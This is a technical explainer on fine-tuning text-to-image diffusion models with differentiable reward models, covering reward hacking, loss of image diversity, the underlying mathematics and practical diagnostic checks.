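# Reward hacking and loss of diversity when image generators are trained on reward gradients

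## How a reward gradient trains an image generator

Reward-gradient training fine-tunes a text-to-image generator so that its pictures earn higher scores from a second neural network, the reward model. The generator, or base model, has already learned to produce pictures by training on a large collection of captioned images. The reward model gives an image, often together with its prompt, a score meant to stand for human judgement. Because the reward model is differentiable, software can compute how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training passes this derivative, called the reward gradient, back through the generator to its weights. Scores rise quickly, but if training runs too long, the pictures tend to get worse in ways that the score does not reflect, or they come to look alike.

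### From noise to picture

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. To pre-train one, developers mix a clean image x_0 with random noise ε in known proportions, x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε, and train a network to predict the noise. The network ε_θ(x_t, c, t) has weights θ and takes the noisy image x_t, the prompt c and the step number t as inputs.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise x_T and counts down to x_0, often in 50 steps. At each step the widely used DDIM sampler (from "denoising diffusion implicit models") first solves the mixing equation for a guess at the clean image:

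x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t

It then mixes that guess with the predicted noise again, at a slightly lower noise level:

x_{t−1} = α_{t−1} x̂_0 + σ_{t−1} ε_θ

The early guesses are blurry and the later ones are sharper. DDIM adds no new noise during these steps, so the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same image, and the 50 steps together form one differentiable function. Stable Diffusion, the base model in most of the experiments below, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image called the latent. A separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

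Nearly everyone samples with classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt (∅), and the sampler pushes past the first prediction in the direction away from the second:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, t)]

The guidance weight w sets the strength of the guidance. Reward training changes the network's parameters, while guidance changes only how the sampler uses the network.

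### The reward models

Four reward models are used often. The oldest is the aesthetic predictor of LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open image datasets. The other three, all from 2023, are ImageReward (Xu, Liu and colleagues, *ImageReward*), PickScore (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, *Pick-a-Pic*) and HPSv2 (Wu, Hao and colleagues, *Human Preference Score v2*). Three of the four build on CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one vector space so that a picture and a fitting caption are close together.

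| Reward model | Network | Human data behind it | Prompt as input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor V2 | Linear model on CLIP image vectors | Ratings of single images from three collections, among them AVA (250,000 photographs from a contest site, most with scores from 1 to 10) | No |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text network, with a small scoring head | 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts, by trained annotators | Yes |
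| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H, fine-tuned | 583,747 choices by users of a web app, between pictures made from their own prompts | Yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 798,090 choices, by a team of 57 contractors without art training | Yes |

The aesthetic predictor is the simplest of these, though some descriptions call it "linear" and others "multi-layer". *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, from the image-quality library IQA-PyTorch, shows that the scoring head stacks five linear layers with the non-linear functions between them commented out, which is algebraically the same as one linear layer. The score is therefore a weighted sum of image features, and it increases in the same direction in feature space for every picture, whatever the prompt.

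PickScore and HPSv2 score a picture by the inner product of its vector with the prompt's vector. Their developers trained them on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, modeling the probability of choosing picture 1 as exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)), where s_1 and s_2 are the pictures' scores. This formula depends only on the difference between the scores, whose units have no meaning of their own. Papers also report HPSv2 on different scales, so an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 scores about 27, 2.7 or 0.27 depending on the paper.

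A good reward model predicts a person's taste about as reliably as another person does, which still leaves many errors. On their own test set, Wu and colleagues found that HPSv2 picked the human favourite 83.3% of the time and PickScore 79.8%, while two people agreed 78.1% of the time. On ImageReward's test set, where all the pictures come from Stable Diffusion, HPSv2's accuracy fell to 65.7% and agreement between people to 65.3%. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore (70.5%) did better than human experts (68.0%) on their data, though the experts had to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt, and random guessing scored 56.8% under the same rules for ties. Some of the errors are systematic. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore at times scored the prettier picture above the one that fitted the prompt. All these tests used pictures from ordinary generators, none of which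 had been trained against the scorer.

*HPSv3* (2025) introduced a successor to HPSv2, but most of the evidence on reward gradients comes from experiments with these older scorers.

### The objective, and the path of the gradient

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced the method DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) and wrote the goal of training as

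J(θ) = E[r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c)]

Here sample(θ, c, x_T) is the whole chain of denoising steps from starting noise x_T to finished picture, r is the reward model, and E is the average over training prompts and starting noises. Training adjusts θ to raise J. When r is the aesthetic predictor, it does not depend on the second c.

One training step goes as follows. The generator makes a picture and the reward model scores it. Backpropagation through the reward model, whose own weights stay fixed, gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. The decoder's derivatives turn this into a gradient on the final latent x_0. From there the gradient travels back through the sampling steps, last step first. The same weights θ act at every step, so each step contributes a term, and the optimiser moves the weights along the sum. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*,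 write out this chain and liken it to a recurrent neural network. In the notation used here, with the decoder counted as part of r:

∇_θ r = Σ_{i=1…T} ∂r/∂x_0 · [∂x_0/∂x_1 · ∂x_1/∂x_2 · … · ∂x_{i−2}/∂x_{i−1}] · ∂x_{i−1}/∂θ

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights at step i on that step's output. The product in square brackets carries this effect forward to the finished latent. It contains no matrices for the final sampling step (i = 1) and 49 for the first of 50 steps.

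That long product can become very large, and Clark and colleagues measured gradients that grew with the number of steps they went back through. Backpropagation also uses a lot of memory, because it needs the network's intermediate values from every step. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who introduced the AlignProp method in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that Stable Diffusion would need about 1 terabyte of GPU memory at batch size 1.

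Two devices bring this down. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices, A and B, added beside each adapted weight matrix W_0 of the frozen base model, so that the layer computes

h = W_0 x + BAx

Only A and B are trained. Their product BA starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. This let Prabhudesai and colleagues train 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million and use about half the memory. The other memory-saving technique, gradient checkpointing, stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It cut their memory use from 512 GB to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU, but required extra computation. After training, multiplying BA by an adapter scale between 0 and 1 gives a model between the base model and the trained one.

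### Where each method cuts the chain

Most methods pass the gradient back through only the last K sampling steps, where K is called the backpropagation depth. Only the terms from i = 1 to K then remain in the sum above. The earlier steps still run, but the software treats their result as a constant.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, stops sampling at a random step among the last ten or so of 40. It predicts the clean image directly from that step, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient back through that step alone. Xu and colleagues chose this range because ImageReward's scores distinguished good predictions from bad ones only after about 30 steps. ReFL also keeps training the generator on ordinary captioned images to slow overfitting.

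Plain DRaFT generates the finished picture and sends the reward gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. DRaFT-K sends it back through only the last K steps. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") uses K = 1, then adds a little noise to the finished picture, removes it with one more denoising step, scores the result, and adds that gradient to the first. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-LV with two such noised copies per picture was about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, though it used about 10% more computing.

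During training, AlignProp repeatedly picks a new random value between 0 and 50 for K, the number of denoising steps the gradient passes back through. In earlier experiments, the gradient passed through every step, and within two epochs the model was producing the same picture for every prompt.

The developers disagree about the best depth. Xu and colleagues found training on the last step alone "very unstable", but DRaFT-1 trains this way and slightly outscored ReFL in Clark and colleagues' comparison. After 10,000 training steps, Clark and colleagues measured HPSv2 scores of 0.303 at K = 50, 0.343 at K = 10, 0.350 at K = 5 and 0.347 at K = 1, against 0.270 for the base model. Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose scale is ten times larger, instead found a higher score at K = 10 (3.14) than at K = 1 (2.91) after 100 epochs, and the highest with a random depth (3.30). The two groups used different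 prompts and training lengths, and both ranked depths by the same score they trained the models on, so neither ranking establishes which depth is best.

Training with K = 1 can change more than an image's finishing touches, even though the gradient passes through only the last sampling step. The adapter is active at every step, so what it learns from the last step also affects the earlier ones. When Clark and colleagues switched a trained adapter on for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The adapter had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

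Later work has looked for ways to send the gradient to the early steps without computing the long product. Dou and colleagues keep the computation for only one step, which can be anywhere in the chain, and send the gradient directly to it. They report about 90% less computing than full backpropagation. Their derivation also covers flow-matching models, a newer family of generators that learn a direction of travel from noise to image.

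### Why people use it

The main appeal of reward gradients is that they train a generator faster than reinforcement learning, which was previously the usual way to train on a reward. The standard comparison in 2023 was DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. DDPO works with any reward, even one that isn't differentiable, but it learns from a single number per picture, while a reward gradient gives a direction for changing every pixel.

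In 2023 Clark and colleagues reported maximising the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO's developers reran their experiments for this comparison because the published results came from code with a bug. Clark and colleagues' small runs took 2,000 training steps at batch size 4, or 8,000 images in total, and finished in about 1.5 hours on four TPUv4 chips. They used 50 DDIM sampling steps, a guidance weight of 7.5, a learning rate of 4e-4 and adapters of rank 8. The large runs, on human-preference scores and far more prompts, took 10,000 training steps at batch size 16 with adapters of rank 32, and finished in about 8 hours on 16 chips.

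Prabhudesai and colleagues found a smaller but still large gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the same four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours. The target was modest, since the base model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts. All of these figures measure how fast the score rises, not whether people like the resulting pictures.

### Two faults to keep apart

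Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score in ways that people would not call an improvement. Mode collapse means losing variety, within one prompt or across prompts, until the outputs are nearly identical. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. Clark and colleagues describe the collapse of their aesthetic model as an instance of reward hacking.

A model can show reward hacking and still produce varied images. Clark and colleagues' large model, trained on a mix of three rewards, sometimes drew elaborate pictures for prompts that asked for a simple drawing. Such pictures can differ widely from one another and still all be too elaborate. Conversely, a model might return the same attractive, well-lit portrait for every starting noise. Each copy would look fine on its own, so the repetition is visible only in a set of pictures. The reward model can't penalize it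 because it scores one picture at a time.

Fixing either reward hacking or loss of diversity does not necessarily fix the other. When Clark and colleagues added a large bonus for differences between the pictures in a batch, diversity increased, but the aesthetic score fell and the pictures came out overly stylised.

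## Recognising an exploited reward in the images

Comparing images from the base model and the trained model shows what a reward has done to a generator. If both models use a deterministic sampler such as DDIM and the same prompt, starting noise and guidance weight, every difference comes from training. It helps to include prompts from outside the training set, because the changes spread. In 2023 Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with only 45 animal names as prompts, and the new style also appeared in images of other subjects.

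Bad pictures can come from failed optimisation as well as from an exploited reward. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, ran DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts with HPSv2 as the reward, and the model produced irrelevant pictures or plain noise. Its HPSv2 score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.2685 for the base model to 0.2464. Their explanation is that DDPO needs a good estimate of the average score for each prompt, and with so many prompts each one came up only about five times. In reward hacking, the training score rises while the pictures get worse, so it helps to check the score curve before looking for an exploit.

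### Colour and finish

Clark and colleagues trained separate models on the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2, using the same animal prompts, and the resulting pictures looked quite different. Training on HPSv2 made the pictures more colourful and less like photographs. A model that combined the PickScore and HPSv2 adapters produced pictures that were more saturated and more detailed than the base model's.

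Deng and colleagues also saw more vivid colours and more detail when they trained on either score with prompts such as "A painting of a deer". They used DDPO and their own method, PRDP (Proximal Reward Difference Prediction), which trains the generator to predict the difference in reward between two of its own pictures. Neither method uses reward gradients, so the vivid colour seems to come from the scorers rather than the training method.

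Strong colour can suit a painting, and may be why people chose one picture over another for HPSv2's training data. It becomes reward hacking when the prompt asks for a photograph and the score keeps rising as the image looks less like one.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with HPS-v2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. Training on it can make images overly smooth and glossy, and sometimes overexposed throughout. In one example, the generator responds to a prompt for a minimalist picture with an oily, heavily rendered one, which gets a high score from HPS-v2.1 but a low one from a person. When the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture and rescored the picture, its score fell.

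That result suggests a quick test, which is to add "realistic" to the prompt and score the same picture again. HPS-v2.1 compares the picture's vector with the prompt's, so any added word will shift the score a little, even for a good picture. The test therefore also needs the base model's picture for that prompt as a comparison. If the trained model's picture loses much more, its higher original score probably came from its finish.

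In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained two newer flow-matching generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, on PickScore or HPSv2. The trained models produced images with over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting. The white balance looked wrong, and the contrast was so strong that shadows turned black and highlights white. None of the three training methods they used sends a reward gradient back through the sampler.

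They connect the harsh look with the size of the model's predictions. At each step a flow-matching model predicts a velocity, a vector that sets the direction and speed at which the sampler moves the latent. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, these vectors became 5% to 15% longer than the base model's. Suppose every vector grows by a fraction δ and keeps its direction. Starting from noise ε, the sampler then overshoots the original latent x_0 and ends at

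x_0′ = (1 + δ) x_0 − δ ε

If velocities are too long by a fraction δ, the average squared length of the latent grows by a fraction of about 2δ, because x_0 and ε are almost uncorrelated. Velocities that are 10% too long therefore increase it by roughly 20%. In the decoded image, this increase appears as extra variation around the average brightness and colour. Pan and colleagues found that training raised the variance of brightness within images by 24% in one setting and 46% in another.

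PickScore and HPSv2 may not reward this harsh contrast. For 6,400 pictures, Pan and colleagues calculated how the score would change if the velocities grew slightly. Some scores would rise and others would fall, and the spread was 3 to 100 times as large as the average effect. When they penalised the extra length of the velocities during training, scores stayed almost the same, but two multimodal language models used as judges preferred the new pictures in all seven settings. Training can therefore produce harsh contrast even when the reward model doesn't score it higher. The size of this effect under reward gradients is still unknown.

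Too much classifier-free guidance can produce a similar look. Pan and colleagues note that guidance also lengthens the velocities, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) mentions colour saturation as a side effect of guidance. It therefore helps to check that both models ran with the same guidance weight before blaming the reward for a harsh or oversaturated picture.

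### Texture that crowds out the subject

It is easiest to see how a generator exploits a score when the score is a simple formula. Clark and colleagues trained one model to make pictures that JPEG compresses badly. They compressed each picture x_0 to a quarter of its size (c), decompressed it (d), and used the squared difference between the original and the result as the reward:

r(x_0) = ‖x_0 − d(c(x_0))‖²

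JPEG mainly discards fine detail, so a picture scores highly if it has a lot of fine detail to lose. The trained model filled both subjects and backgrounds with intricate patterns. When training went too far, the texture displaced the content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. The formula doesn't take into account what the picture shows, and the extra arms presumably raised the score by adding edges.

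Other reward formulas had equally visible effects. When Clark and colleagues reversed the sign of the JPEG reward, the model drew simple subjects on single-colour backgrounds. They also rewarded images for differing from copies of themselves rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the model produced stylised black-and-white images, probably because squared pixel differences are largest between extremes such as black and white.

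A neural network used as a reward can have similar weaknesses, but they are harder to predict. Clark and colleagues prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that ResNet-50, an image classifier, gave to the label "cat". The trained model mostly kept each animal's shape but gave it a cat-like texture. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier relies on texture, and they cite a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues that found the same bias in networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

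A classifier of this kind is easy to exploit because the fur can change while the rest of the animal stays the same. The prompt is still "mouse", so the base model's pre-training makes a mouse's outline more likely than a cat's, but cat-like fur fits easily on a mouse-shaped body. If the classifier treats fur as strong evidence for "cat", the probability it assigns to "cat" rises as soon as the fur changes, and the gradient keeps pushing the model towards cat-like fur. A classifier that also required a cat's ears and muzzle would give little reward for fur alone.

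The CLIP-based reward models are different networks, so this experiment does not establish that they depend on texture to the same degree. An easy way to test for such an exploit is still to show the picture to someone who has not read the prompt and ask what it depicts. If they answer "a mouse with strange fur" while the classifier's label is "cat", the score depends on surface texture.

### Pictures that no longer fit the prompt

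The LAION aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input, so a picture of the wrong subject can score as well as a picture of the right one. Deng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on the predictor's score, using 45 animal names as prompts, for 250 epochs of 512 scored pictures each. By the end, the model produced similar pictures whichever animal the prompt named.

Their own method failed in the same way when they used only a weak KL penalty, the training term that discourages the model from moving away from the base model. It also reached higher aesthetic scores than DDPO. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the pictures still showed the right animals and scored better than the base model's. Neither method uses reward gradients, so the exploit doesn't depend on them and can occur with any method that optimises this score hard enough.

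A reward model that takes the prompt as input makes this less likely, but training can still pull pictures away from what the prompt asked for. Clark and colleagues trained their large model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly almost every time, while the base model did so less than half the time. But it had also become less accurate about style, drawing elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for simple ones.

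Clark and colleagues call this over-generalisation. Detail probably raises the preference score for most prompts, and too few training prompts ask for plain images for the model to learn an exception. This fault is easy to miss because on ordinary prompts the extra detail looks like an improvement. A test set should therefore include a few requests for line drawings, flat icons or empty rooms.

A reward that measures only how well an image matches its prompt may not penalise poor drawing, since a badly drawn raccoon at a sink can match its caption as well as a good one. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP's similarity between image and prompt as the reward, the similarity rose, but image quality declined after many training steps.

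Newer generators can lose prompt fidelity too. Chen and colleagues trained Black Forest Labs' generator FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 alone. They used DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that compare several pictures made for the same prompt. They also tested the trained models on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the prompt's objects, combined as described.

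| Model | HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | GenEval | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untrained | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.315 |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.293 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.283 |

The trained models also failed to draw some well-known characters, such as Iron Man. A reward model that takes the prompt as input can therefore still give higher scores to images that follow the prompt less well.

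GenEval also has gaps when it serves as the reward. Liang and colleagues used their reinforcement learning method to raise the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.20 to 0.98, sampling without guidance in both cases. But they found that models trained on GenEval alone often drew the right objects with a simplified or missing background, and repeated the same structures across images. These faults could appear very early in training. GenEval checks objects, so an empty background does not lower the score.

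Rewarding an object detector's scores can have the opposite effect and fill a picture with one thing. For the prompt "a bowl of fruit", Clark and colleagues used a strawberry detector as the reward. The bowls held more and more strawberries as training went on. The reward added up the detector's scores for every strawberry it found and had no term for how many a person would expect in a fruit bowl.

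### Lost variety

Pictures can become too similar within one prompt or across prompts, and each problem needs its own test. Generating several images from the same prompt, changing only the starting noise, tests variety within that prompt. Asked for a sailor, a base model normally varies the pose, framing and background. If the trained model turns every starting noise into the same upright figure in front of the same harbour, it has lost variety within the prompt.

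You can check variety across prompts by changing the prompt and looking for features that stay the same when they should not. In December 2025 Chen and colleagues named this pattern preference mode collapse. They define it as a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs. They look for it in the identity of the people pictured, the artistic style, the layout and the tone, which includes exposure and contrast.

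All four can narrow together. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-dev trained with either DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. When a prompt asked for a "low key" image (dark, with deep shadows) or for black and white, both versions produced their usual look instead. On DivGenBench, which Chen and colleagues built to measure this narrowing, training with Flow-GRPO reduced the artistic style coverage score from 0.179 to 0.044. Liang and colleagues also found that training on human-preference rewards often led to recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

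Preference mode collapse overlaps with the faults of colour and finish. A single overexposed picture is a fault of finish, but if the pictures of a night street, a snowfield and a candlelit room are all overexposed, the model has also lost variety.

DivGenBench covers only part of the problem. Its prompts name the feature that should vary, so it tests whether the model delivers variety on request. A model could do well on it and still draw every sailor in the same pose when the prompt doesn't specify the pose. A model could also vary the pose with each new starting noise but give every sailor the same face.

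In the worst cases all variety disappears at once, as it did in AlignProp's early runs and in Clark and colleagues' models trained on the aesthetic score. Clark and colleagues' models produced better pictures than the base model before they collapsed. Saving a fixed set of test pictures at regular intervals shows when the pictures stopped improving and began to converge.

### From symptom to cause

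Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the one to suspect first. Each check compares the trained model's images with those the base model generates using the same prompts, starting noises and guidance weight.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or unrelated pictures | Unstable training, if the training score has fallen too | Look at the score curve |
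| Strong colours, glossy surfaces, overexposure | HPSv2 or HPS-v2.1 gives this finish high scores | Add "realistic" to the prompt and score the pictures again |
| Over-sharp edges, harsh contrast, odd white balance | Predictions that grew too large in training, or too much guidance | Compare the variance of brightness |
| Fine patterns everywhere, extra limbs | A score that depends on pixel detail | Compare JPEG file sizes and count the limbs |
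| The right shape with another object's surface | A classifier that relies on texture | Ask someone who has not read the prompt to name the object |
| The same subject whatever the prompt | A reward model without the prompt as input | Change the subject in the prompt and keep the starting noise |
| Rich detail where the prompt asks for a plain picture | Preference scores that favour detail for most prompts | Ask for a simple line drawing |
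| The right subject, badly drawn | A reward for matching the text alone | Judge the picture without the prompt |
| The right objects on an empty background | A reward that checks only the objects | Use prompts that describe a setting |
| One pose and background for every starting noise | Loss of variety within the prompt | View 16 pictures for one prompt side by side |
| One face, style, layout or tone across prompts | Preference mode collapse | Ask for different ages, several art styles and a black-and-white picture |

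## Why the collapse happens, and why it is fast

Researchers disagree about why reward training ends in near-identical pictures. Clark and colleagues attributed the collapse of their aesthetic model to "deficiencies in existing rewards" and argued that finding these deficiencies quickly would help people build better rewards. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) reject this explanation in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They argue that aiming for the highest average score leads to collapse with any reward, and they offer a proof.

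If Clark and colleagues are right, a better reward model would cure the collapse. If Jena and colleagues are right, the collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model, so the training objective needs a second term.

### The proof

Take a single prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x, and r(x) the score of that image. Training on the reward alone looks for the p that maximises

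E[r] = ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, with ∫ p(x) dx = 1 and p(x) ≥ 0

Jena and colleagues build the first constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, β:

∫ p(x) [r(x) − β] dx + β

Each image now contributes to the total separately. If an image scored above β, giving it more probability would raise the total without limit, so β must be at least the highest score. Any probability on an image that scores below β lowers the total, so the best p is zero there. If β were above the highest score, p would be zero everywhere and could not add up to one. So β equals the highest score, and the image x* with that score gets all the probability.

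p*(x) = δ(x − x*)

The symbol δ stands for a Dirac delta, a spike that holds all the probability at one point.

Suppose a generator draws three pictures of a sailor equally often, and they score 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, for an average of 0.29. Always drawing the first picture would raise the average to 0.30, and nothing in the objective offsets the loss of the other two. The best solution would be the same if the gaps between the scores were a thousand times smaller. Reward models are far less precise than that. In their developers' tests, HPSv2 and PickScore disagreed with the human choice on between one pair in six and one pair in three. Training can therefore discard good pictures over score differences that mean nothing to a person.

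The same argument applies to each prompt separately, so the proof gives one best image per prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor does not use the prompt, so its best image is the same for every prompt. This fits the models that drew the same picture whichever animal the prompt named. For PickScore or HPSv2, the proof does not predict a single face or style across all prompts. Such narrowing presumably comes from features that raise these scores for almost every prompt, and from the model using the same weights for all prompts.

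### What the proof depends on

The proof needs a single best image. Jena and colleagues do consider ties. If several images x_1*, x_2*, … share the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good:

p*(x) = Σ_i w_i δ(x − x_i*), with Σ_i w_i = 1

They then assume that the reward is not "flat" at its maximum, and conclude that the result lacks diversity. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If a scorer gave every good picture of a sailor the same top score and every bad one a lower score, any mixture of good pictures would be optimal, including one as varied as the base model's. The objective would then neither force a collapse nor protect the variety.

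The assumption is reasonable for existing reward models, because a network with a continuous output almost never gives two different pictures exactly the same score. But the result depends on it, so Jena and colleagues go too far when they say that the result holds for any reward function. They also say that it holds for any fine-tuning algorithm, including DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. DPO's objective penalises moving away from the base model, so a proof about unpenalised reward doesn't cover it.

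The proof also needs a model that can take on any distribution p. A real generator is a network of fixed size, often with only a small adapter to train. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not reach the optimum, and they turn to experiments instead. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, a larger model of the same family, on PickScore or HPSv2, and found a substantial loss of variety even with adapters. In one example, they asked SDXL for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, using six starting noises. The base model varied the pose and the background, but the model trained on PickScore hardly varied either.

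The dispute is partly about words. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a model that produces only a very small set of samples, which is mode collapse. Their explanation of mode collapse is the better one. Even if a scorer rated every picture exactly as people do, one picture could still score highest, and maximising the average score would remove all the others. Clark and colleagues' phrase can cover this if "the reward" means everything people want from training, including variety, but a score for one picture at a time can't measure variety.

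The surviving picture is often a bad one because errors in the reward model can give a bad image the highest score, which the proof does not cover. In Jena and colleagues' own experiments, models trained on PickScore or HPSv2 matched the prompts less well than the base model, as measured by CLIP similarity, and their pictures looked more like cartoons even when the prompt asked for a photo. A more accurate reward model could correct this and still leave the generator with one picture per prompt.

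### A generator with one variable

The proof describes where training would end, not how it gets there. A toy example, meant only as an illustration, shows the path. Suppose the generator produces a single number instead of an image:

x = μ + σz

Here z is the starting noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The parameter μ is the typical output and σ is the amount of variety. Let the reward be

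r(x) = −(x − a)² / 2

which has its peak at x = a. For one sample, the reward gradient with respect to the output is a − x. By the chain rule, the gradient is a − x for μ and (a − x)z for σ. Averaged over the noise, these become a − μ and −σ. With a step size of 0.1, one training step is therefore

μ ← μ + 0.1 (a − μ)

σ ← σ − 0.1σ = 0.9σ

Every step removes a tenth of the remaining variety. The table starts from μ = 0 and σ = 1, with the peak at a = 2.

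| Training steps | μ | σ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.50 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | −0.87 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 22 | 1.80 | 0.098 | −0.02 |

After 22 steps σ has fallen below 0.1. The typical output μ approaches its target a at the same rate as the variety σ shrinks, so σ is already small by the time μ is close to a. The average reward is −[(μ − a)² + σ²] / 2, and σ² accounts for 0.5 of the initial shortfall of 2.5, so one fifth of the total gain in reward comes purely from lost variety.

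The target a does not appear in the update for σ. Even if μ started at the peak, where training could not improve the typical output, σ would still shrink by a tenth at every step.

By contrast, a linear reward, r(x) = x, has a gradient of 1 for every output. Each step raises μ by 0.1, while the gradient for σ is z, which averages to zero. All outputs therefore move up together and stay the same distance apart.

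The difference between the two cases is curvature. With normally distributed noise, integration by parts gives

d E[r] / dσ = σ · E[r″(x)]

where r″ is the second derivative of the reward. One step of size 0.1 thus multiplies σ by 1 + 0.1 · E[r″]. The slope of the reward moves the outputs, and its downward curvature squeezes them together. The quadratic reward has r″ = −1 everywhere, hence the factor of 0.9. If it curved one tenth as strongly, the factor would be 0.99 and σ would need 230 steps to fall below 0.1. An upward curve would spread the outputs out.

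This also shows what a more tolerant scorer would do. If the reward were constant within some distance of a and fell off only outside it, the squeeze would all but stop once nearly every output lay in the flat part. (A KL penalty would instead make σ settle at a value above zero.)

A restricted generator can lose variety that the objective would have allowed it to keep. Suppose the reward in the example had two equally high peaks, at −2 and 2. An unrestricted generator, like the one in the proof, could put half of its outputs at each peak and still maximize the reward. The generator in the example can only produce one bell curve, and any bell curve wide enough to reach both peaks also puts outputs in the valley between them, where the reward is lower. It therefore gets the highest average reward by shrinking onto one peak.

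Real reward models are curved too. The LAION predictor ends in a linear layer, but the CLIP network between the pixels and that layer is far from linear. An image can also vary in many directions, and each would have its own curvature. If the example applies to these models, a trait that barely affects the score, such as which way a sailor faces, should keep its variety longer than one for which the score falls sharply away from the highest-scoring value, such as the lighting. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require measuring how sharply PickScore or HPSv2 scores change with each trait.

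### Why gradients get there sooner

In the example, reinforcement learning would shrink σ too. It estimates the same average gradient, but from much less information. DDPO gets one number per picture, while a reward gradient has a derivative for every pixel and colour channel, or 786,432 numbers for a 512 × 512 picture.

We can calculate the size of this effect in the toy generator. At the start of training, with a = 2, the reward gradient for μ from one sample has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. A policy gradient estimate, the type DDPO uses, multiplies z/σ by the difference between the sample's reward and the average reward. Its mean is also 2, but its variance is 10.5, so it needs about ten times as many samples for the same precision.

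The gap widens as the output gets larger. Suppose the generator produced 1,000 such numbers, each with its own μ, and the score were the sum of their rewards. The reward gradient for each μ would still have a variance of 1. The policy gradient for each μ would have a variance of about 4,500, because it is estimated from the single total score, which also varies by chance with the other 999 numbers. The pixels of a real picture depend strongly on one another, so this figure is a poor guide to the size of the gap for images.

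The gaps in actual training runs are smaller but still large, from about 25-fold to more than 200-fold. In Clark and colleagues' comparison, DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, while their own small runs used 8,000 in total. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared pictures after 2, 8 and 14 weight updates. DDPO had changed little in the early stages, while ReFL, which sends the gradient through one step, was already over-optimised after 14 updates.

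Noise in the estimate explains only part of the difference. DDPO can exploit an error in the reward model only after generating an image that the error scores too highly, and the base model may almost never generate one. A reward gradient doesn't need such an example, because it gives the direction in which changing the current image would raise the score, even if no earlier image has changed in that direction.

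To make an adversarial example, people hold a classifier's weights fixed, compute how its output changes with each pixel, and use the result to alter the picture until the classifier mislabels it. Reward-gradient training starts with the same gradient calculation. Clark and colleagues call the mice with cat-like fur from their classifier experiment "diffusion adversarial examples".

Unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, which changes the pixels of one image, training on reward gradients changes the generator's weights. The exploit must therefore be something the generator can draw, which is probably why it appears as visible fur and not as faint noise. A generator that has learned an exploit can also repeat it in every image it makes.

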